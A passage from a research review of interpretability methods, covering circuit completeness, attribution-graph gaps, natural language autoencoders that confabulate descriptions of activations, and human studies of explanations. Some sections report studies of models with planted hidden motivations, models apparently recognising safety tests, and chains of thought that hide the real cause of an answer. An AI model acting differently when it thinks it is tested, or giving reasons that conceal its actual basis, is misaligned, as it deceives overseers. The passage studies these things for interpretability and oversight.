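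The circuit also fails to explain most of the model's mistakes. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, found that the circuit made the same choice as the model on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. Average agreement across all sentences can't reveal this, because mistakes are rare. In one of their test sets, the model was wrong on 225 of 26,000 sentences, so a circuit that reproduced none of its mistakes could still agree with it 99.1% of the time.

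Mistakes are often close calls, so a small difference between the circuit and the model can change the answer. But the circuit still did worse on mistakes than on correct answers that were equally close.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the missing parts and restored 63 combinations of a head and a position in the sentence. On new sentences, the share of mistakes that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while its agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Adding a similar number of random parts achieved less. In one case, a restored part changed what the name movers attended to, which made the circuit answer "Courtney" instead of "Sara", as the model does. The original account of the name movers therefore seems correct but incomplete. Other parts of the model also influence them, and including those parts makes the explanation much longer.

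A single circuit may not even describe every correct answer. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for each sentence, and the circuits clustered by sentence format. The circuits may still be parts of one mechanism, as with the circuits Bayat Makou and colleagues compared.

### The unexplained remainder

In an attribution graph, the error terms measure part of what the explanation leaves out. If a layer's output in some direction is 10 and the transcoder features supply 8, the error term supplies the other 2. Arrows lead from the error term to later features, so those features receive the correct total. But nobody can trace where the 2 came from, because no arrows lead into the error term.

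These error terms aren't small. The largest set of transcoders that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an average relative error of 21.7%, even with about 235 features active at each word. The errors can also fall where an explanation is needed. In one test, a user disguised a request for a password-stealing program by scrambling the spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal.

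An error term is correct only for the prompt it came from, and only if nothing in the model is changed. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to the original model and to the local replacement model. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew considerably over later layers. A graph that reproduces an output exactly can therefore still be unreliable for predicting the effects of editing the model.

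### Attention held fixed

A graph also takes the model's attention weights as given. For example, when a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally" because some of its heads attend to the word that followed the earlier "Aunt". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to this prediction, but not why the heads attended to it.

The same thing happens with a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, where option B is 1945. The graph traces the answer "B" to features that respond to the text after "(B)". It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step happens in the attention layers. The researchers studied the case separately and found three features that seem to mark correct answers, and interventions confirmed that these matter. How the attention layers use them is still conjecture.

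Better transcoders of the same kind wouldn't help here, because they don't replace the attention layers. Someone would also have to explain the attention weights. Each weight connects two words and depends on pairs of features, one from each word. With 235 active features at each word, there are about 55,000 pairs. Most of the researchers' interventions don't explain the weights either, because they hold attention at its original values.

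These gaps help explain why Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight, by their own judgement, from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Half of the words, or nearly all of them

Without error terms, researchers can test how well the transcoders stand in for the original layers. In the test by Ameisen and colleagues, a full replacement model picked the same next word as the original 50% of the time. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, report agreement of 97.3% to 98.7% for replacement models of four Qwen-3 language models. The conditions were very different:

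| | Ameisen and colleagues | Mao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | An 18-layer research model | Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights |
| Prompts | Varied text from a public dataset | Fixed templates for three memory tasks |
| Words tested | Only words the model got right with less than 80% confidence | The next word at one fixed place in each template |
| Error terms | Left out | Not stated |
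| Agreement | 50% | 97.3% to 98.7% |

Mao and colleagues studied software that lets a language model save facts about a user and look them up later. In one of the three tasks, the model must add, update or delete a memory, or do nothing, so the template has only four sensible continuations. Ordinary text usually has many more, and Ameisen and colleagues had deliberately excluded words that were easy to predict. If Mao and colleagues included error terms, close agreement would be almost automatic. Their figures also come from only 150 prompts per model, so the difference between 97.3% and 98.7% is two prompts.

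The comparison therefore doesn't show that transcoders improved from 50% to 98% between 2025 and 2026. To find out, someone would have to test both kinds of replacement model on the same varied text, without error terms.

Researchers can get high agreement without finding the mechanism. The replacement for the smallest Qwen-3 model had 98.7% agreement, but Mao and colleagues couldn't find a circuit in it for extracting facts from a conversation. Removing the ten features that recurred most often in their graphs had no detectably greater effect than removing random ones. The computation may have been spread over many features or taken place in the attention layers, which the researchers held fixed.

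### Pruning one graph

Researchers also discard parts of an explanation to make it readable. Ameisen and colleagues published four versions of the graph for a prompt that ends "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG". They measured completeness as the share of the important inputs to the graph's nodes that come from features still in the graph, rather than from error terms or pruned nodes.

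| Influence on the output kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (the default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The first cut removes 99 nodes and lowers completeness by only 0.04. The last removes 28 nodes and lowers it by 0.12, about ten times as much per node. A graph small enough to take in at a glance therefore leaves out some of the most informative parts.

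The diagrams in the main text of such papers are simpler still. They merge similar features and leave out dull but necessary ones, such as those that detect that a prompt is a maths problem. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much these diagrams explain, so even the 0.58 in the table may be too high for the diagrams most readers see.

Pruning may add less error in other models. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) traced graphs in an image generator, again with error terms and fixed attention. Pruning left the graphs with less than half their nodes and about a tenth of their arrows, and raised the average error by about 4 percentage points. However, the authors never pruned the error terms, and each graph explained only one feature, at one place in the image and one step of generation. The graphs also covered only 16 of the generator's 57 blocks of layers.

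### A mechanism revised twice

Filling in what an explanation leaves out can also change the account of the mechanism. The network that adds numbers on a circle performs one kind of group operation, which is a rule that obeys a few laws and combines two items into a third. Another group operation takes two ways of shuffling five cards and finds the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. There are 120 such shuffles, so there are 14,400 pairs.

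In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed that networks solve such tasks by a general version of the circle method, in which the network represents each shuffle as a matrix (a grid of numbers), multiplies the two matrices and gives the highest score to the shuffle whose matrix matches the product. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander and colleagues argued that the units instead sort shuffles into blocks of equal size, such as all those that move a particular card to the top, and use the blocks to narrow down the answer.

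Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found further structure in the units and used it to bring the two accounts closer together. They then tried to turn each account into a proof of the network's accuracy, as Gross and colleagues had done for networks that pick the largest number. Using their own account, they proved high accuracy for many of the networks, but not all, while the earlier accounts alone gave them no useful guarantee of accuracy.

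That failure showed that the earlier accounts were less complete than they might have seemed, but not that they were false. A proof has to assume the worst about everything an explanation omits, so an account can be right about the main steps and still omit too much to guarantee anything.

### What a claim of completeness would require

Anyone who claims that an explanation is complete should state which behaviour and inputs it covers, and which parts of the model it takes as given. The explanation should reproduce the model's mistakes on those inputs as well as its successes. Zhang and colleagues regard this as necessary but not sufficient, since a circuit could give the same wrong answers for other reasons. Researchers would also have to show that the unexplained remainder makes no important difference, and explain any attention weights they held fixed.

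The hardest requirement is to show that no backup parts are missing. The completeness criterion must hold for every subset of the 26 heads in the GPT-2 circuit, about 67 million in all. Researchers can search for subsets that violate it, as Wang and colleagues did, but a search that finds none doesn't prove that none exist. A proof can rule out such violations for a small network with few possible inputs, but nobody has a comparable method for a large language model.

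Ameisen and colleagues say the goal for a whole model is a set of readable units and connections that hold for every input. They acknowledge that each of their own graphs holds for only one prompt, and Barez and colleagues still list incompleteness among the field's open problems. Until that changes, the evidence supports only limited claims, such as that 26 heads in GPT-2 small are mostly responsible for choosing between two names in 15 kinds of sentence, at least when the model chooses correctly.

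## Whether plain-language accounts of a model's internal states are true of it

Even a pruned attribution graph leaves dozens of features for researchers to label and interpret. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a newer method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which produces readable English directly. An autoencoder is a network that converts its input into a code and then rebuilds the input from that code. In an NLA, the input is an activation from a language model and the code is a few lines of English.

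### From an activation to English and back

An NLA needs three copies of the same language model. Training leaves the first, the target model, unchanged because the researchers want to explain its activations. The second, the verbalizer, receives one activation in its prompt, where the numbers for a word would normally go, and writes four or five short passages about it. The third, the reconstructor, is cut off after the layer that produced the activation. It reads the verbalizer's text, but not the activation, and outputs a list of numbers that should match the activation.

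Training improves the verbalizer and the reconstructor at the same time. It moves the reconstructor's numbers closer to the true ones and makes the verbalizer more likely to write the kind of text that led to small reconstruction errors. Nobody has a correct description of any activation, and training doesn't require one.

The usual score for the round trip is the fraction of variance explained:

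FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) ÷ (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation).

If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructions give 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15 ÷ 0.5 = 0.7. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the reconstructions are no better than guessing the mean. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached 0.6 to 0.8. Like fidelity, FVE compares outputs and doesn't measure whether any sentence in the text is true.

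### What keeps the text readable

The round trip doesn't require readable text either, since the verbalizer and the reconstructor could develop a private code. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from plain copies of the target model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense because it had never processed an activation in place of a word. In some early runs, the text stayed garbled even as FVE rose.

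Training therefore begins with a "warm start". Claude Opus 4.5 reads text and lists the features that a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. Both copies then train on pairs of these lists and the matching activations, which gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. In the main phase of training, a penalty grows as the verbalizer's wording moves away from what it learned in the warm start.

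The researchers tested for a private code by paraphrasing the finished descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. They still expect that enough further training would produce a code. The readable style also has a drawback, because it comes from one model's guesses about what another might be computing, and those guesses are mostly summaries of the text.

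### Evidence that the descriptions are informative

On five tests with known answers, the descriptions became more informative during training for all three Claude models in the study. Some gains were small, such as a rise in accuracy from 83% to 86% on one test. A language model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five, so these tests show only that information reaches the descriptions.

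In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) looked for information that a model has but can't report. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to judge the age of a blogger, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. The model was more accurate when it read natural language autoencoder (NLA) descriptions of a few of its own activations than when it read the text itself, for almost all of the 32 ways of asking.

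Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the descriptions by intervening on the model. They returned to the couplet in which "grab it" rhymes with "rabbit", this time with Claude Opus 4.6. At the line break, the NLA's description already referred to a rabbit. They edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They then ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, though some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited description had no effect on this model.

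A further experiment makes it less likely that the edit simply promoted the word "mouse". The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and made the matching change to the activation, the model gave odd numbers more often. However, the model's behaviour on this prompt was fragile, and the result doesn't seem to replicate on the public version of the model.

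The most convincing case involves evidence from outside the model. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Descriptions of the model's internal states referred to that language well before the answer began, often before the prompt contained any plausible clue to it. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in its original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

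NLAs can also help find a model's hidden motivations. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the method, reports a test on a model that researchers had trained to have such a motivation. Without access to the training data, an automated auditor found it in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% with other tools.

### False claims about the input

Many of the descriptions' specific claims are false. Anyone can check claims about the target model's input against the input itself. For Claude Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about themes were right, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about other details. For example, on a passage about Korean history, the NLA's description had the right subject, historical records of the Joseon dynasty, but included a source that the passage didn't mention.

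The share of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training. Deleting a true claim tended to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the descriptions for themes and trusting a claim more if it recurs at several neighbouring words.

The problem is worse for smaller models. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) examined four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. The source text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of the NLAs' claims. Lek and colleagues also trained their own NLAs for three open models, and unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved.

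Yet the same descriptions were informative. Given only a description from one of the released NLAs, a language model picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. One source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gave three different names, all wrong, but a reader could still tell that the text was about someone's real name.

### Starting from false descriptions

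In a 2026 experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model, researchers tested how far the result depends on the warm start. They trained two NLAs the same way, except that for one they told Claude to make every statement in its summaries false but related to the text. When summarizing an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from fishing villages in 14th-century Portugal.

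They then ran both NLAs on 1,000 new texts. Another Claude model split the descriptions into claims and judged whether each was "plausible", which here meant true of the text. Jacovi and Goldberg use the word to mean convincing to people.

| Starting summaries | FVE after warm start | Final FVE | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
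| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from false descriptions reconstructed activations almost as well as the one that started from ordinary descriptions, though its descriptions contained less than a tenth as many true claims. A high FVE is therefore poor evidence that a description is true. Training for reconstruction made the false descriptions slightly more truthful and the ordinary ones much less truthful.

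One possible reason is that the reconstructor gets most of its information from a few true words. Even when Claude invented the rest, it usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA trained on only the part of each summary about the end of the text still reached an FVE of 0.67. Another possible reason is that the false claims varied with the text in a regular way, so the reconstructor could learn what each kind indicated.

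Training did remove some falsehoods. In another version of the experiment, every starting summary ended with the same call for the destruction of Carthage. This sentence disappeared within the first 12% of the main training phase. Because it was the same for every activation, it couldn't help tell them apart. A false claim that varies between activations can help distinguish them, and training provides no incentive to remove it.

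The experiment used one small, fairly old model and 20,000 documents, a fifth as many as the original training recipe used. Claims about Claude Opus 4.6 were far more accurate, so the 7.6% figure shouldn't be applied to large models. The conclusion about FVE is less likely to depend on size, because the NLA for Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE, about 0.61, than either of the small ones, even though its claims were true much more often.

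### Identifying a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this weakness comes from the test itself. The reconstructor needs only enough information to identify an activation in order to rebuild it, not information about what the activation does.

A verbalizer might describe a state as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and call it the model's decision to soften bad news. The list of words identifies the state. The rest is a claim about the state's role, and the reconstructor may be able to rebuild the state without it. Replacing that claim with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new words changed the reconstruction. A description could therefore score well even if it is wrong about what the state does.

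Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a related point. Suppose a program swaps "Texas" and "California" in everything the verbalizer writes, then swaps them back before the reconstructor reads it. Every reconstruction is the same as before, but a person who reads the text in between learns the wrong state. In general, if V is the verbalizer, R the reconstructor and σ any reversible way of rewriting texts, then

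(R after σ⁻¹) after (σ after V) = R after V.

Therefore, however high the FVE is, it can't guarantee that a reader will learn the truth. The proof doesn't show that trained NLAs swap meanings in this way, and the warm start makes a wholesale swap unlikely. Denamganaï also accepts that good reconstruction and true descriptions may tend to go together in practice.

He tested this on two open models. For each conversation, a language model wrote a short true account and up to eight near-copies with one or two claims changed. Another language model, the judge, then had to pick the true account using the NLA's description. Scores run from 0%, the judge's result when given a description of a different conversation, to 100%, a perfect result. The descriptions were little help, with scores of 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. When the judge could read the conversation itself, it scored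 92% to 100%. The descriptions helped much more in telling which conversation an account belonged to, with scores of 58% to 74% for Qwen.

Other researchers have changed the descriptions to see what the reconstructor relies on. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed one specific claim at a time and found that the reconstruction clearly depended on only about 2% of them. Dingeto regards this as a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive. A forum post, *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation*, reports an experiment that replaced all names, numbers and quotations at once. FVE fell by 0.22, compared with 0.07 when the topic and style were rewritten, even though about 90% of the specific claims were unsupported. The two results may be compatible, because when only one detail changes, the others can still identify the activation. In both cases, a reconstructor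 can do well even if the details are untrue.

Šekrst and Geld also question what the interventions show. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description altered the model's choices, so the activation influences them. But the activation might represent a belief about rewards, the wording of the instructions or a tendency towards even numbers, and the edit could have the same effect in all three cases. This is a fair objection to the word "belief", but the edited description correctly predicted the direction of the change, which is more support than reconstruction alone can give.

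### When other methods can't check the claim

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat NLA descriptions as hypotheses and check their findings by other methods. In one case, they rigged a calculator to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before it used the calculator and then relied on its own result. An attribution graph supported this account.

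Šekrst and Geld object that such checks are missing where people most want to use NLAs. One important use is to detect a model's unstated belief that it is in a safety test, which nobody can observe directly. Anthropic reports signs of this belief in the descriptions for 26% of problems in a well-known coding test, but for less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The signs became less common when researchers made test prompts more realistic, and they rose or fell when researchers pushed the model's activations towards or away from awareness of being tested. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state triggered by artificial-looking prompts could produce the same results. These results are evidence that some internal state distinguishes tests from normal use, but not that this state is a belief.

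One proposal is for NLAs to report what identifies a state separately from what the state is supposed to do. Researchers would test a sample of the claims about the state's role by intervention. They would also publish the error rate for claims about the input, as a minimum estimate of the error rate for claims that nobody can check.

Another way to check a description is to see whether it helps predict behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected thousands of surprising behaviours and edited the prompts to find their causes. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently caused most of these errors.

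Karvonen and colleagues then asked a language model to predict which edits would change a behaviour. Its predictions were no better with an NLA than with the transcript alone, and two other tools for reading activations didn't help either. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour. But for edits that did change the behaviour, they stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases.

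Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. Denamganaï found such information in one setting. He put a hint in multiple-choice questions and ran the model again without it to see whether the hint had caused the answer. A linear formula could detect the hint's influence from the activation, but the NLA's descriptions never mentioned the hint. *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, a blog post, reports a partial success in which descriptions could mention a cue's influence but not whether the cue had changed the answer. At least some of this information therefore seems to be lost when the verbalizer turns the activation into text.

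### Attempts to reduce false claims

In Flow-NLA, Lek and colleagues' version, the reconstructor receives a copy of the activation blurred by random noise, along with the description, and has to remove the noise. This change rewards the verbalizer for some information that would otherwise go unrewarded. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. A description that rules out up and down is informative, but right and left still average to zero, as all four directions did. With the description alone, the reconstructor's best single guess therefore doesn't improve, and the verbalizer gets no reward. If the reconstructor also has a blurred copy that lies between right and up, it can use the description to tell that "right" is correct, and the verbalizer gets a reward.

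| Model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, usual training | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The descriptions remained about as informative, but most of their claims were still unsupported.

A more direct method is to reward accuracy. The forum post describes an experiment that rewarded the verbalizer for using names and numbers that appear in the input. The share of matching names and numbers rose from 12% to 42%, while FVE stayed at about 0.41 to 0.42. The experiment used only one model, and the check only looked for exact matches, so a correct name could still appear in a false sentence. Bazzani and Mossing had a language model reward true claims and penalize false ones during a short final phase of training. This made the claims considerably more accurate, but using the reward throughout training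 made the text vague. They also found that longer training on reconstruction made NLAs worse at some tasks, such as revealing how a model had solved a maths problem.

Dingeto instead trained the target model to keep chosen facts easy to read from its activations. In an artificial setting, the text produced by new NLAs then gave those facts correctly nearly every time. On a small pretrained language model, it did so only 44% to 46% of the time, but almost never without the extra training. Like the designs that build explanations into a model, this method requires developers to decide in advance what should be readable.

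All these methods check claims about the input or facts derived from it, and none rewards a verbalizer for correctly describing what an activation does.

### Models' own stated reasons

A language model can also explain itself in words, by writing out its reasoning before it answers (a "chain of thought") or by giving reasons afterwards. In a 2023 study, Turpin and colleagues ordered the options in multiple-choice questions so that the correct answer was always in the same position. This pattern influenced the models' answers, but their reasoning didn't mention it and gave other grounds for the biased choice.

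Šekrst and Geld see the same problem in chains of thought as in NLAs. Training can reward a correct answer without requiring a true account of how the model reached it, just as it can reward a good reconstruction without requiring a true description. But a chain of thought comes before the answer and can affect it, so it may be part of the procedure it describes, whereas an NLA's description comes from a separate model and has no effect on the target model's answer.

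*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that models' explanations of themselves are unlikely to come from genuine introspection and that existing tests of their faithfulness are unsuitable. A model may give different answers on different runs, so a single run is weak evidence. Asking for an explanation can also make the model's answers less accurate, and the explanation may then not apply to the answer it would have given without the request.

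Recent results suggest that models can learn to predict their own behaviour better. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether a particular edit to a prompt would change their behaviour. The models improved on new cases, including prompts from a different source and a test with planted hints that they hadn't trained on. Training them to explain their behaviour in their own words gave weaker, mixed results. Even the better predictions aren't evidence of introspection, since a model could learn which edits usually matter without examining its internal states.

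## Whether people understand more from simpler explanations

Someone who understands every sentence of a short English description of a model's internal state may still be unable to predict what the model will do next. Researchers therefore measure explicitness by giving people explanations and setting them a task.

### What to measure

The most common task is prediction. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and predicts what the model would do with a changed input. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) credits this distinction to Hase and Bansal.

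People can often guess a model's output without help, so the useful figure is

gain = (accuracy with the explanation) − (accuracy without it).

Suppose people correctly predict 70% of a bank model's decisions from the applications alone, because the model's criteria roughly match their own idea of a good borrower. If they reach 75% with an explanation, it has improved their accuracy by only 5 percentage points, however clear it looks.

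People who can predict a model's output may still use the model badly, so researchers also test whether people notice its errors and make better decisions with its help. The time needed to understand an explanation also matters, since one that takes an hour may suit an auditor but not a customer at a bank counter.

Counting rules or features is much easier than testing whether people understand an explanation. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, used software that scores a list of rules on seven such measures, including the number of conditions and how often two rules apply to the same case. How well these measures approximate the reader's effort depends on the task. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) tested whether people could tell from explanations which model was more accurate, and found no evidence that the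 number of features made a difference.

Another shortcut is to replace the human readers with a program. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* trains two models to predict a third model's outputs, one with explanations and one without. It uses the difference in their accuracy to estimate how much the explanations would help people. But *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that language models in this role can bypass the explanation. If a model can already predict the answer without the explanation, its score is weak evidence of how much the explanation would help a person who can't.

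### Apartment prices from two features or eight

The largest experiments with human readers come from Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Some had a model with two features and others a model with eight. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The two-feature formula, in dollars, was

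price = 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet − 260,000.

The researchers chose ordinary apartments for which the two models' rounded predictions were the same. A visible formula is a built-in, completely faithful explanation, so the experiments varied how much people had to read without varying how faithful the explanation was.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on 10 apartments and then saw 12 new ones. Those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. People who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions best, while those who saw the eight-feature formula did worse than people who saw no formula.

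Being able to predict the model didn't lead to better decisions. For ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-feature formula followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions. On average, participants would have done better by accepting the model's prediction.

The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, which made the model's predictions far too high. For an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, the two-feature model gives

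1,050,000 + 726,000 − 260,000 = $1,516,000.

People who could see the formula corrected this prediction less than people who couldn't. Anyone looking for the fault could find it in the formula, which adds $350,000 for every bathroom, even in a one-bedroom apartment. But the participants were trying to estimate a price, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted them from the odd layout.

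The second experiment used lower prices and had much the same results. In the third, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and a visible formula no longer made them worse at correcting the model. In the fourth, the formula again made people worse at this, but the effect essentially disappeared when a message warned them about the unusual combination of rooms. The problem therefore seems to be what people pay attention to, and developers can reduce it by asking people to make their own estimate first or by flagging unusual cases. The experiments covered only laypeople and one simple kind of model, so a specialist might have spotted the fault unaided.

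### A music program that explained itself

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, varied both how truthful explanations were and how much they covered. Seventeen people without a background in computer science listened to songs a program had chosen for them and read explanations on paper. After each song, a researcher asked why they thought the program had recommended it.

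The program picked songs by combining the votes of 100 decision trees. The most truthful explanations described this procedure and showed a sample of the trees. Less truthful ones showed a surrogate, either a single tree or a question about one feature, such as loudness. To make explanations more complete, the researchers added details such as a diagram of the whole process, the program's confidence and a longer list of listeners with similar tastes.

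The researchers scored each person's understanding by subtracting incorrect statements about the program from correct ones.

| Truthfulness | Completeness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Three of the four best scores, and the most trust in the explanations |
| Medium | Medium | Mostly among the lowest scores |
| High | Low | Some of the worst scores, and more requests for clarification |
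| Low | High | Second-best average score, but the least trust |

The researchers had expected the medium version to be the best compromise, but people learned most from the longest and most truthful explanations. This counts against the assumption that laypeople always understand more from shorter explanations. However, each group had only four or five people, so replacing a few participants could have changed the ranking. A researcher also questioned the participants after every song, which few users of a music service would tolerate.

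Every participant at some point believed that the program used information it didn't have, such as the tone of the singer's voice, even though one sheet listed everything it used. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, describe the same danger of users inferring something false that the explanation never stated, and propose pairing explanations to counter it. A shorter explanation leaves more gaps for readers to fill with guesses, so it may be worth adding a few words about what it doesn't cover.

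### Equally simple, but less faithful

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, varied how correct explanations were and kept their form the same, the reverse of the apartment experiments. They showed 200 people wavy lines that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, depending on whether one short stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley. A heat map highlighted a stretch of the same length, but for three of the four groups the researchers had shifted it partly away from the right place. Each person practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted the AI's decision on 20 more, where guessing would be right half the time.

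| Overlap with the right place | Average share of correct predictions | People who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People predicted clearly worse at 70% and 55% than at 100%, and nobody in those two groups got more than 75% right. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Every group got an explanation, so the low scores don't show whether the shifted maps misled people or merely didn't help.

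The experiment provides clearer evidence than the music study that truthfulness matters. In the music study, explanations that were both truthful and complete produced the best scores, but truthfulness alone showed no clear benefit, and Kulesza and colleagues concluded that completeness was more important. Earlier studies comparing existing heat-map methods found no clear link between measures of faithfulness and people's predictions. Baer and colleagues point out that those studies used photographs, where people can often recognise the answer for themselves, and that the methods also differed in appearance.

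Many people were still unsure even with a perfect heat map, because it showed them where to look but not what to look for. Prediction is also an imperfect test of understanding. Of the 23 people with perfect maps who predicted at least 80% of the decisions correctly, only 12 named the right pattern, while 9 named a wrong one and 2 named none.

People's own reports of their understanding were even less informative. With perfect maps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. So did 40% of the 70% group and 37% of the 55% group, although both groups' predictions were close to chance. Asking users whether an explanation was clear therefore can't replace testing what they learned from it.

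### Useful without being faithful

An explanation can help people predict a model's answers even if it doesn't describe the model's reasoning. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked language models yes-or-no questions and collected their explanations. People and other language models then predicted how the original models would answer altered versions of the questions. For example, "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" might become a question about a sports car. The part with human participants covered 50 questions, each with seven altered versions, and used only GPT-4's explanations.

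Both kinds of reader predicted better with the reasons than without them, even though such reasons may not reflect how a model reached its answer. This may be because the reasons contain facts and assumptions that also apply to the altered question. Like a high-fidelity surrogate, they can then help readers predict the model's outputs even if they describe its steps incorrectly.

Longer reasoning didn't clearly help more. When the reader was a weaker language model, step-by-step reasoning raised its accuracy by an average of 30.2 percentage points, and a justification written after the answer raised it by 31.5. For a stronger model, the gains were 14.9 and 15.6 points. The stronger model gained less because it could already predict many of the answers. Human experts might gain less for the same reason, but these results from language models don't establish that.

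### Plausibility

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems. It differs from both explicitness and faithfulness, since a reader can understand an explanation perfectly and still reject it. "Asthma lowers the predicted risk" was a clear and true statement about the pneumonia model, but a doctor would find it an unconvincing reason to expect a patient to survive.

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested how plausibility affects trust. They first asked 47 law students which facts about a defendant a model that helps judges decide on bail should use. The students most often objected to race and gender, and most wanted the model to consider prior jail time and missed court dates. They then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the other two, along with three surrogates that had nearly the same fidelity. Each of 41 students saw either the model or one surrogate and said whether they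 would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Race and gender | Earlier jail and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| First surrogate | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Second surrogate | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Third surrogate | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

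The surrogates could leave out race and gender because other facts in the records are correlated with them. Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between 9.1% and 88% is too large to dismiss. All the explanations were lists of rules that the students could read, but they misjudged the model because those rules weren't the ones it used.

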